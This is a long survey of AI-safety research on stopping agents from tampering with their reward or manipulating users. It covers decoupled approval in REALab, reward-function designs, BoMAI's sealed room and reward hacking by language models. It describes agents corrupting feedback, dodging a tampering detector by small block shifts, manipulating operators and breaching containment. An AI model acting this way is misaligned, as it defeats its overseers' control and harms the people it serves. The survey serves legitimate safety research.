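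Tastes are unstable in this simulation because they drift even under random recommendations, and no change to the objective could have kept them fixed. Farquhar and colleagues also could not calculate a corrected return, as they had for barging, because they did not know which tastes would have been right.

Loyalty changed at about the same rate with or without the method, as intended. But in the original experiments, changes in loyalty caused the simulated audience to collapse to a single type of user. The objective can therefore still reward a recommender for losing readers who are hard to predict, because the designers classed loyalty as robust rather than delicate. The method leaves designers to decide what counts as delicate, which is a moral judgement.

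Even a decision to protect "tastes" leaves it unclear what to protect. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which can conflict. It also cites evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, patients favour a treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A designer who interviews users to record their starting preferences may therefore change those preferences.

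### Effects that no experiment can measure

The simulation was a favourable case because its designers had written the rules by which tastes change, so they could compute what would have happened otherwise. For real users, someone has to estimate what would have happened, and experiments generally can't determine this over more than one step.

Suppose an article keeps a reader on a site for an hour instead of five minutes. The longer visit produces more clicks today, which the objective should count, and also shifts the reader's tastes, which it should ignore. The calculation must therefore combine the clicks the reader makes today after an hour's visit with the tastes the same reader would have tomorrow after a five-minute visit. We can't observe both, because no reader can stay an hour and also leave after five minutes. Comparing a group given long visits with a group given short ones doesn't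 solve this, because it doesn't show how the two responses are related in the same person.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved the general result in 2005: experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if and only if the action influences some variable from which one path to the outcome is kept and another is cut. The robust state that follows the action is such a variable in a problem with several steps, but the difficulty does not arise when there is only one step. It can be avoided in simulators because their programmers can justify assumptions about how the two responses are related. Milder assumptions can sometimes bound the effect.

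Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when they choose treatments based on their effects through only some biological pathways. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) notes that identifying such effects requires more than sequential ignorability, which is roughly the assumption that no unmeasured factor confounds the treatment, the intermediate variables and the outcome. It recommends using these effects for data in which the omitted intermediate variable is only weakly associated with the others. A reader's tastes probably don't meet that condition, since they are closely related to almost everything the reader does on a site.

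Farquhar and colleagues reasonably reply that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, provided it does not depend on the action. A poor estimate would then make the agent less useful but not manipulative. This defence covers errors about how the delicate state would have evolved, but not errors about how the reward depends on that state, which can bring the manipulation back.

### Side-effects that track the reward

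Armstrong and Gorman (2021) used a mobile game to raise this problem in *Counterfactual control incentives*. An algorithm chooses a new player's first opponent to maximize how much the player then spends. If it chooses a better player with an expensive weapon, the newcomer may blame the defeat on the weapon and buy one. To remove the incentive to change the newcomer's opinion of the weapons, the designer has the algorithm predict purchases from the newcomer's original ranking of them.

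In the first version, the algorithm chooses between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better in play. The newcomer learns from either defeat that swords are useful. With the original ranking restored, the algorithm predicts that the newcomer will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it has no reason to prefer the manipulative match.

In the second version, the costly weapon is a mace, and watching someone fight with a mace also teaches the newcomer how to use one. The algorithm's data now contain only two kinds of player. Some saw a longsword, learned about swords, kept their original ranking and bought the sword. Others saw a mace, learned about maces, came to overrate them and bought one. The calculation requires data on a third kind, who learned about maces but kept the original ranking, and the data contain none.

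The algorithm can explain the purchases equally well by the players' rankings or by their knowledge. The method works if the algorithm uses rankings. If it uses knowledge instead, it predicts that newcomers will buy maces even with their original rankings restored, and it keeps matching them against mace-wielders as though nobody had changed the objective. More data might include a few players of the missing kind, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then treat everyone as it would treat the artist.

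The researchers who had developed the control-incentive criterion agreed that side-effects remain possible, and renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because an agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. I think Armstrong is right about the mace, where the agent behaves as it did before the repair. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, later defined a broader "impact incentive", which covers influence on a variable whether it helps the agent gain reward or is only a side-effect.

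Holtman responded by treating the newcomer's knowledge as delicate too. That deals with the mace, but other variables may carry the same information, and each one added to the list of delicate variables leaves the algorithm less able to increase purchases. Holtman observed that if the list grew long enough, it would be simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator.

Even an agent that predicts perfectly can cause harm if the actions its objective favours happen to correlate with harmful effects. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content, judged by the user's present views, is also content that would radicalise them. A recommender that got no credit for changing those views would still show it. Finding such a case proves that a system is unstable, but it is hard to prove that none exists. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat stability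 as a matter of degree, to be assessed empirically. They think stability is most plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures.

### Changes that people would have wanted

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight objectives for people whose preferences can change. They class path-specific objectives with those that evaluate actions by the preferences a person would have had without the AI. In their notation,

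$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind, $R_\theta$ for the rewards as judged from it, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for a policy of doing nothing. This is a policy baseline with inaction as the default.

One of their examples shows what can go wrong when a frozen model supplies the preferences instead. Bob would rather not see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would come to believe them and want more. If the model is frozen before that happens, the system shows him none, but if it is frozen afterwards, the system shows him conspiracy theories constantly and even tries to draw him back in if he begins to lose interest. Retraining the model from time to time may not help, because once Bob believes the theories he would ask for more of them.

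Using the preferences Bob would have had without the AI avoids some of this, but it doesn't help with the second character, Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, and without the AI he would go on wanting that, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and so changes his preferences into ones that its advice violates. The assistant gains nothing from the change itself, so this is another harmful side-effect.

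The baseline also gives the AI no credit for helping people improve on what they would have wanted anyway, which is much of the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing only policies that the person would rate at least as highly as doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Kanwal and Tran would instead have designers govern how preferences develop, so that people still endorse the changes on reflection. But designers would then have to judge which changes are good, which path-specific objectives were designed to avoid.

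Cutting a causal path sometimes removes everything the agent could gain. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested the method in two small games where one player sends a signal and another acts on it. In both, they cut the path from the signal to the other player's decision.

In the first game, a defender who is strong 90% of the time either holds its position or retreats, and an attacker sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for the action that suits its strength. Always holding the position, which deceives the attacker whenever the defender is weak, averages 2.9 points. The path-specific agent learned the honest policy, which averages 2.8 points, only 0.1 less.

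In the second game, the signaller sees a number and the other player bets on it. The signaller earns a reward when the bet is right, and occasionally a larger one when the bet is wrong in a particular way. All of its reward depends on the other player's decision. When the objective left out that path, every policy scored the same, and the signaller learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. An alternative method, which checked each candidate policy for deception and rejected the deceptive ones, found the best honest policy in both games. This method needed a safe policy to start from and had to check every situation, which is feasible only in games this small.

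## Asking for approval of an action that was not taken

Path-specific objectives need an estimate of how the delicate part of the world would have developed if the agent had acted differently. When the delicate part is the feedback that the agent learns from, a designer can sometimes avoid needing that estimate by having the agent take one action, ask its overseer to evaluate another, and learn only from the answer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed this method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* for agents that can corrupt their own feedback, a problem the paper calls tampering.

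Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward reaches the learner intact. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that this assumption fails when the agent and the source of its feedback are parts of the same world. Their example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user becomes easier to please and the ratings rise, so the action has influenced the reward recorded for it.

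### Two draws from one policy

The feedback here is approval, a reward for how good an action looks to an overseer. The overseer is supposed to take an action's long-term consequences into account, so the learner can optimise approval myopically. At each step, the decoupled version of the algorithm does the following:

1. It observes the current state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy and, independently, a query $k$ from the same policy.
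3. It executes $a$, which moves the world to a new state $s'$.
4. It receives the overseer's approval of $k$, which the effects of $a$ may have corrupted.
5. It adjusts the probability of $k$ in proportion to the approval received, and makes no update for $a$.

If $k$ is always the same as $a$, this is ordinary training on approval.

Uesato and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions. The overseer's true approval is 1 for the desired action and 0 for the tampering action, but executing the tampering action adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. The learner can therefore observe four values:

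| | Desired action executed | Tampering action executed |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about the desired action | 1 | 11 |
| Asked about the tampering action | 0 | 10 |

A learner that is given approval values only for the action it just took gets 1 for the desired action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled learner gets all four values, one for each combination of action taken and action queried. Whichever action it took, the value is 1 higher when the query is about the desired action.

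The general argument is short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the amount that the new state adds to it. The expected policy-gradient update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\right].$$

The corruption separates out because $a$ and $k$ are independent. The last factor is zero because a policy's probabilities add up to one, so a bonus that every query shares can't raise them all. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

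This method requires the corruption to be additive and to depend only on the state that follows the executed action, not on the query. The executed and queried actions must be drawn independently given the current state and policy. The overseer's uncorrupted approval must also be accurate for the result to be what the designer wants. Some assumption about the corruption is unavoidable, because no algorithm can learn from feedback that has been overwritten with a constant.

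Independence within each step isn't enough for every algorithm. When Uesato and colleagues tried Q-learning on the two-action example, the learner usually came to prefer tampering even with separate draws. Whenever its policy favoured tampering, it both tampered more and queried tampering more. Across training, queries about tampering therefore coincided with inflated answers, although they never caused the inflation. The same kind of correlation caused the Q-learner to fail in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma test. Making larger updates for queries that the policy rarely chooses corrects the problem. With this correction, the learner preferred the desired action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15% of runs without it and none with plain approval.

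### Blocks that store the reward

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world, to test whether agents tamper when they have the chance. It has no separate reward channel and stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block, the offset block, corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other, the base block, corrupts every later reading.

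In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Their results, averaged over two training runs per agent, were:

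| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Plain approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Plain approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Non-embedded ideal, trained on incorruptible rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

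The ideal agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably accidental.

Plain approval is already myopic, and it produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. But myopia only removes the reason to seek out blocks. The plain approval agent gathered apples as intended until its route brought it near a block, then threw the block and collected the false reward at once. Decoupling also removed the reason to throw a nearby block. With policy gradients, it cut tampering from 18% to 6%, a larger difference than the variation between runs, although the gain in return was too small to mean much. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a recommender optimizing only one step ahead still has a reason to show clickbait, because clickbait raises engagement immediately.

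Decoupling adds more when the agent's ordinary route often gives it a chance to tamper. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random worlds in which each state corrupts the feedback by its own amount, so that no route avoids corruption. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all of these worlds, while plain approval did so in only 35%. But in a second REALab task, every myopic agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. The approver in that task had been trained to disapprove of tampering, whereas the approver in the main task did not take tampering into account.

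The detector shows the weakness of relying on disapproval alone. This neural network, trained on labelled examples, caught every tampering episode by an agent it had not seen before. But when the researchers used it to penalise the agent during training, the agent learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

### Corruption that doesn't cancel

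The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. Suppose tampering in the two-action example adds 10 only to the feedback for queries about tampering. If the policy tampers with probability $p$, the average feedback is $10p$ for queries about tampering and 1 for queries about the desired action. Training then discourages tampering when $p$ is below 10% and encourages it above that. Decoupling still helps, since under plain approval tampering would receive feedback of 10 at any $p$, but safety depends on how often the policy tampers at the start of training. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee holds when such actions are rare enough.

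Corruption makes this worse if it is both lasting and selective, because one lapse then affects every later question. An agent that tampers on 1% of steps has more than a 10% chance of having tampered by the eleventh step, which is enough to cross the threshold if the agent can't tell whether the corruption has already happened. Corruption that is lasting but not selective does little damage. A displaced base block, for example, shifts all later answers equally, which adds noise without favouring any action.

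The personal assistant could go wrong in either way. The method can handle a user who becomes more generous in general, because that user inflates every rating equally. It can't handle a user who has acquired a taste for addictive games, because that user will approve more of games in particular, today and tomorrow, whatever the assistant does in the meantime.

An outer loop that selects policies by their recorded approval can also restore the incentive to tamper. Decoupling cancels a bonus shared by all of one policy's queries, but not differences between policies. In the original two-action example, the average recorded approval is 10 for a policy that always tampers and 1 for a policy that never does, so an engineer who kept the run with the highest recorded approval would keep the policy that tampers. In the random worlds, the plain approval agents had higher recorded approval than the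 decoupled agents but lower true approval.

Even when the corruption cancels on average, the learner has to detect a difference of 1 among answers that vary by 10 depending on which action it executed. This takes more samples, each of which requires a judgement from the overseer. The REALab agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, which was possible only because a neural network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval. A human overseer would also have to judge actions without ever seeing their results, and accurately foresee their long-term consequences.

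People would find it easier to judge broad actions, such as "go to the kitchen", than individual motor commands. But a broad action can set off a long sequence of smaller ones, so a single approved step might include the tampering. Uesato and colleagues see this as another reason for decoupling, because myopia offers no protection within a step.

### Choosing which reward function does the judging

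An agent that plans for itself doesn't need an overseer's opinion at every step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses two designs for such agents. Both are meant to remove the incentive to rewrite the reward function. Farquhar and colleagues classify both, along with decoupled approval, as special cases of path-specific objectives.

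The first design is current-reward-function optimisation. At time $k$, the agent predicts the future states $S_t$ that its plan would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function, $\Theta_k$. It maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Rewriting the reward function does not directly raise the current plan's score, because the agent does not use the new version to score that plan.

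But the new version will guide the agent's later actions, so an agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its current reward function, even from legitimate corrections. The agent doesn't have this reason if it plans as though its current function will guide all its future actions.

The second design uses a counterfactual reward function, which is the one the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. The agent cannot change that hypothetical feedback by influencing the real user.

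Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid world. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain other tiles lets the agent change the reward for either object.

| Design | What an optimal agent does |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Makes rocks and diamonds both count in its favour, then collects both |
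| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts that the user would have corrected it, and gathers diamonds |

An agent that ignores later changes also has no reason to seek correction, so its success depends on the user stepping in. Until someone corrects it, it acts on any mistake in its current function. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob shows the same weakness in a preference model frozen at the wrong time.

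The counterfactual agent can prepare for corrections that haven't come yet, but it needs a causal model, accurate in both the real and imagined worlds, of how the user gives feedback. It may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. It also has an incentive to find out what the user would have said, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it might do so by forceful interrogation.

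The proofs for both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world. This can fail if, for example, an agent rewrites its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Neither design stops an agent from feeding false input to the reward function's sensors. In another version of the grid world, for example, an agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera.

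### Language models that can reach their own scores

Coding agents now often work in the same folders as the programs that grade them. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested this arrangement on three machine-learning tasks with two language models. When the whole workspace was editable, scripted attacks could change how the score was calculated or read the held-out test data. A defence against one attack left the other open, but a combined defence blocked both. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a language model write access to its evaluator during training, and acknowledges that restricting access is generally simpler than the kind of intervention it studies.

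The sensible first step for files is to lock them. But Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will hold indefinitely as agents become more capable, and no permission setting can keep a chatbot from influencing the opinions of the person who rates it.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tests the effect of cutting the link between a model's own grade and its reward. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions and then graded their answers. On a summarisation task, when the grade was the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model rewarded by an outside measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Self-grades on this task exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not affect it. The remaining overconfidence isn't surprising, since training didn't penalise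 wrong grades.

This way of severing the link is simpler than decoupled approval because the grade has no influence on the reward. None of these experiments trains a language model on approval of an answer it didn't give. A designer could do that by sampling two replies from the model, sending one to the user and asking them to rate the other. But a user who has just read a flattering reply may rate flattery more highly, and this kind of selective corruption doesn't cancel out.

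Decoupling also does not correct errors in the approval itself. *RLHS* (2025) argues that a chatbot trained on users' immediate satisfaction has an incentive to manipulate what they expect to happen, and a misleading answer can earn approval even if nobody acts on it. It proposes showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the answer. However, bringing outcomes into the rating can also bring back reward hacking, as happened when Farquhar and colleagues based approval in *MONA* on how a frozen model completed the task.

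## Sealing the agent in until the episode ends

Decoupled approval can fail when an agent makes a lasting change to its overseer. Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is meant to keep the agent from gaining reward through such changes. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposed locking the agent's computer in a room with the overseer and fixing all of the agent's rewards before the door opens.

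The design is a response to AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner that Hutter devised earlier. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, including the true one, that its reward depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain computer. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that an agent that learned this would, if it could, take over the world to control the keys. BoMAI learns in a similar way, but the room is meant to make such a takeover useless to it.

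### The room and the argument

BoMAI works in episodes. At each step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the computer then records a reward of 0 for every remaining step and ends the episode before the door opens. The next episode starts only when an operator comes in and the door locks again.

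```
actions ──► room ──► this episode's rewards
             │
        (door opens)
             ▼
       outside world ──► later episodes' rewards
```

The argument has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode only.
2. Its actions can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, all of the episode's rewards are fixed.
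4. So no change to the outside world, including gaining power over it, can help BoMAI earn the rewards it is maximising.

In the diagram, no path runs from the actions through the outside world to this episode's rewards. This requires both the walls and the short horizon. An agent with the same horizon and an internet connection could try to seize control of its reward before the episode ended. A sealed agent that also maximised later rewards could send instructions out with the operator that would increase its reward after the operator came back. Within an episode, though, BoMAI can still give up reward now for more later, unlike an agent with a discount factor of zero.

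### A false model that fits the data

The argument shows that BoMAI gains nothing by influencing the outside world. But BoMAI has to learn how its world works, so it may not take this into account when it plans.

Every reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory. One possible world-model treats the reward as the number the operator types, while another treats it as the number that ends up in memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data equally well, and only an attempt at tampering would show which is right. But for an agent using the second model, the best plan might be to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, they start a process that overwrites the memory with a higher number.

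Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee a well-behaved agent, because the diagram describes the real room, while the agent plans with its own model of the room. They call a world-model *benign* if the reward it predicts matches some real quantity that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. The typed number is such a quantity, unlike the final contents of the memory.

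The prior, which is the weight each model has before any data arrive, is meant to exclude the other models. BoMAI plans with the single model that is most probable given the prior and the data. Each model is a program that runs in two phases. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory but can't output anything. During an episode it outputs observations and rewards but can use only $\ell$ cells of memory. Its prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta = 0.1$, ten extra cells make a model ten billion times less probable at the start.

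An accurate program for the real room doesn't need those extra cells. Because nothing passes through the walls during an episode, the program can treat the outside world as frozen and calculate what happened there afterwards, with unlimited memory. A program that bases the reward on later tampering has to output that reward during the episode, so it must calculate the outside consequences of BoMAI's actions in the limited memory, along with everything in the room.

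This reasoning depends on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. To look for evidence, they used a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning agents and took, for each of ten tasks, the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. These networks had layers of 20 and 8 units for the tasks with two and three state variables, the fewest of the ten, and layers of 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 variables. They offer this comparison only to show that the assumption is testable. The comparison is very weak support, because the assumption covers every possible program, and a clever program might be both accurate and dangerous while using little memory.

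David Krueger, one of the researchers behind context swapping, suggested how that might happen in a comment on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a draft Cohen posted online in 2019. To predict an operator's ratings, a model may have to simulate the operator's thoughts about the future, and it could then reuse that work to predict the future. Cohen replied that an operator wouldn't imagine everything an accurate model needs. The draft's prior penalised computing time instead of memory, but Krueger's objection applies to either penalty.

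### The mentor and the theorems

A learner also has to explore, and exploration could be dangerous even in a sealed room. Cohen explained in the online discussion that an agent exploring thoroughly by itself would have to try killing everyone, just to check whether that produced reward. BoMAI instead hands some whole episodes over to a human mentor, who chooses the actions while BoMAI observes the results. The probability of doing so is

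$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the amount BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode about the world and about the mentor's way of acting, and $\eta$ is a constant.

Cohen and colleagues proved the following results, which I have put in plain terms:

| Result | What it promises | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited exploration | The expected sum of $p^2$ over all episodes is finite | The true world and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight, and the prior has finite entropy |
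| Accurate prediction | BoMAI's predictions for an episode converge on the true probabilities, whether it or the mentor is acting | The same |
| Human-level intelligence | BoMAI's expected reward per episode ends up at least as high as the mentor's | The same |
| Eventual benignity | If $\beta$ is small enough, BoMAI will probably plan only with benign models from some episode onwards | The same, plus the Space Requirements Assumption and a computer that nobody has tampered with |

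The first result holds because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Each episode is expected to remove at least $p \cdot \mathrm{IG}$ of it, which is at least $p^2/\eta$, so the sum of the squares must be finite. This doesn't guarantee that the mentor will eventually stop being needed. If $p$ were $1/i$ in the $i$-th episode, the squares would have a finite sum but the expected number of mentor episodes would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, which gives up only the guarantee of further improvement.

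The last result needs a very small $\beta$. In the 2019 version, the true model starts with about $g/\beta$ times the combined weight of all the models that use more memory, where $g$ is the share of the prior that the true program would have without the memory penalty. If $g/\beta$ is 1,000, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to those models forever is at most 1 in 1,000. But $g$ is tiny for a program that describes the whole world, so $\beta$ has to be much smaller still, and nobody knows how to calculate either.

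A small $\beta$ also delays learning. Even at $\beta = 0.01$, a model that needs 1,000 more cells than a cruder one starts out $10^{2000}$ times less probable, other things being equal, and has to make up the difference by predicting better.

### Before the limit

The word "asymptotically" in the first paper's title is an important qualification, because the theorem gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe. It allows any finite number of episodes planned with a dangerous model, and one such episode might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

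The memory penalty gives some protection even in the first episodes, because the probability bound behind the proof limits the chance that a model using more memory than the true one is ever ranked most probable. The remaining risk is from models that are small, inaccurate and not benign, which the Space Requirements Assumption doesn't cover. BoMAI could plan with one of these before it has learned enough about its situation.

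Cohen and colleagues give a reason not to worry much about this, though they admit it is hand-waving. BoMAI should learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this repeatedly. Because it never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for that world. This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but much less so for one built on a language model, which would have been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before its first episode.

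The computer engineer Wei Dai won the largest prize for criticism of the draft, $120, for suggesting that a short program might simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve and discover that their universe's output is being used for predictions. The beings could predict accurately for a long time, then use a false prediction to influence the real world. Cohen put the chance that such programs would dominate a version of the draft's prior at about one in five, which he conceded was very high. The later prior penalises memory use rather than computation time, but it excludes these programs only if they need more memory than the true model, which is part of the Space Requirements Assumption.

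### What the agent can do to the operator

All these guarantees concern the outside world. Inside the room, BoMAI still has an incentive to control the operator's mind, because the operator types the reward. It will manipulate the operator if that earns the maximum reward more easily than doing the task. Wei Dai therefore objected to the draft's description of the whole agent as "benign". Cohen agreed that the design gives no guarantee about what happens to the operator, and changed the word to "unambitious".

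Ending the episode when the door opens gives BoMAI an incentive to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, BoMAI would earn more reward by saying no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital stops giving rewards. Letting the operator give a single reward that ends the episode would remove this incentive.

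BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that it can act on the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the threat and can still ignore it, which is doubtful if BoMAI has already been manipulating them.

Cohen argued more broadly that a manipulated operator is a recoverable failure, so designers can keep adjusting the set-up until it works. They might add a second person who watches the operator for signs of hypnosis and can end the episode. Wei Dai replied that repeated adjustment gives the system more chances to find a catastrophic form of manipulation. An operator might leave with a persuasive but harmful world-view and spread it, even though BoMAI would gain nothing from that. Cohen thought such an extreme effect was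 unlikely unless something was optimising for it.

That is less reassuring because the effect is related to what BoMAI optimises. Ideas that persuade an operator to give full marks are likely to persuade other people too. The same problem arises with Armstrong and Gorman's mace, where the harmful side-effect accompanied the reward.

Choosing among sealed systems by their reward could also favor those that win over their operators. Suppose a company ran a hundred sealed systems with slightly different settings and kept the one with the highest average reward over a year. Operators who went home won over by a system would give it higher rewards when they returned, and might win over colleagues who took the next shift. The company would be selecting for this effect even though no system had planned it.

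### Leaks

Cohen and colleagues describe a room that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, with the operator inside. (They consider the job much safer than coal mining.)

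They assume that information can travel only by matter waves such as sound, moving matter, light or gravitational waves. The hardest route to close is vibration through the solid support under the glass box, which they propose to dampen and then mask with noise. They also consider whether someone outside could track the operator by the neutrinos a human body blocks, but a body blocks only about one every few years.

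Several commenters doubted that any such room could hold a superintelligent system, which might understand physics better than its designers. One suggested that BoMAI's real safeguard is that the operator is easy to fool, since a system that can get full reward that way has no reason to try to break out. On this view, making the operator harder to fool would make the system more dangerous. Cohen answered that BoMAI is safe because it has nothing to gain from the outside world, and accepted that this holds only if the room is secure.

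If the room leaks, so that BoMAI can affect the outside world during an episode and the outside world can affect its reward before the episode ends, then the true world-model includes that path and is no longer benign. The memory penalty can't exclude models that aren't benign without also excluding the true one. Better learning would then make BoMAI more dangerous, because it would be more likely to discover the leak.

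### Acting on the answers

BoMAI exists so that operators can leave and use what they learned, which changes the outside world. The design removes BoMAI's incentive to choose those changes but doesn't make its advice good. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that BoMAI produces answers that look good to a human, whether or not they are good. People who relied on it could quickly fall behind competitors with less restricted AI advisers.

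Cohen replied that people could learn from failures. A cancer researcher could take a proposal out of the room, test it, and return better able to judge the next one. In another episode, the researcher could ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. Wei Dai pointed out that this argument would also be optimised to sound convincing, so it would need its own rebuttal, and the number of possible exchanges grows exponentially.

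The 2021 paper offers two variants that might produce better answers. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question before the operator, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces the reward with a test of how much the operator has learned. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and enters a probability $c$ that it will happen. BoMAI maximises the expected value of a score, which is $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't.

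This second variant has to sever another link, because BoMAI could otherwise improve the score by making the event happen. Cohen and colleagues have BoMAI predict the record of events with a model that doesn't take BoMAI's actions as an input, so its plans treat the outcome as fixed. The room is still necessary, because without it BoMAI could score better by replacing the operator with a better forecaster. The answers also might not address the question. Cohen said of an earlier version that someone who asked how to cure cancer might get a lesson in economics, if that was where their forecasts had most room to improve.

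In every version, the agent can earn reward for a task only if a person or machine in the room can judge the result before the door opens. Such tasks could include checking an argument or running an automated laboratory test, but not managing a company or finding out whether a treatment works over ten years. Longer episodes would allow more ambitious tasks but would keep the operator locked in for longer.

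The other drawback is that nobody can run the algorithm. For its guarantees to hold, it must consider enough world-models to include the true one, which means simulating the entire world as well as the rival models. It then has to find the best plan for the whole episode, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the episode's length. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers will be able to add the same safety features to a practical system once one exists. But such a system would use approximations, and Cohen acknowledged that each one would need checking in case it broke the safety argument.

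## Rewarding each step on foresight instead of outcomes

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is meant to allow longer tasks than BoMAI's sealed room. An overseer predicts how useful each step will be, and the agent's reward depends on that prediction instead of on later outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the method in 2025 for agents trained with reinforcement learning, including language models.

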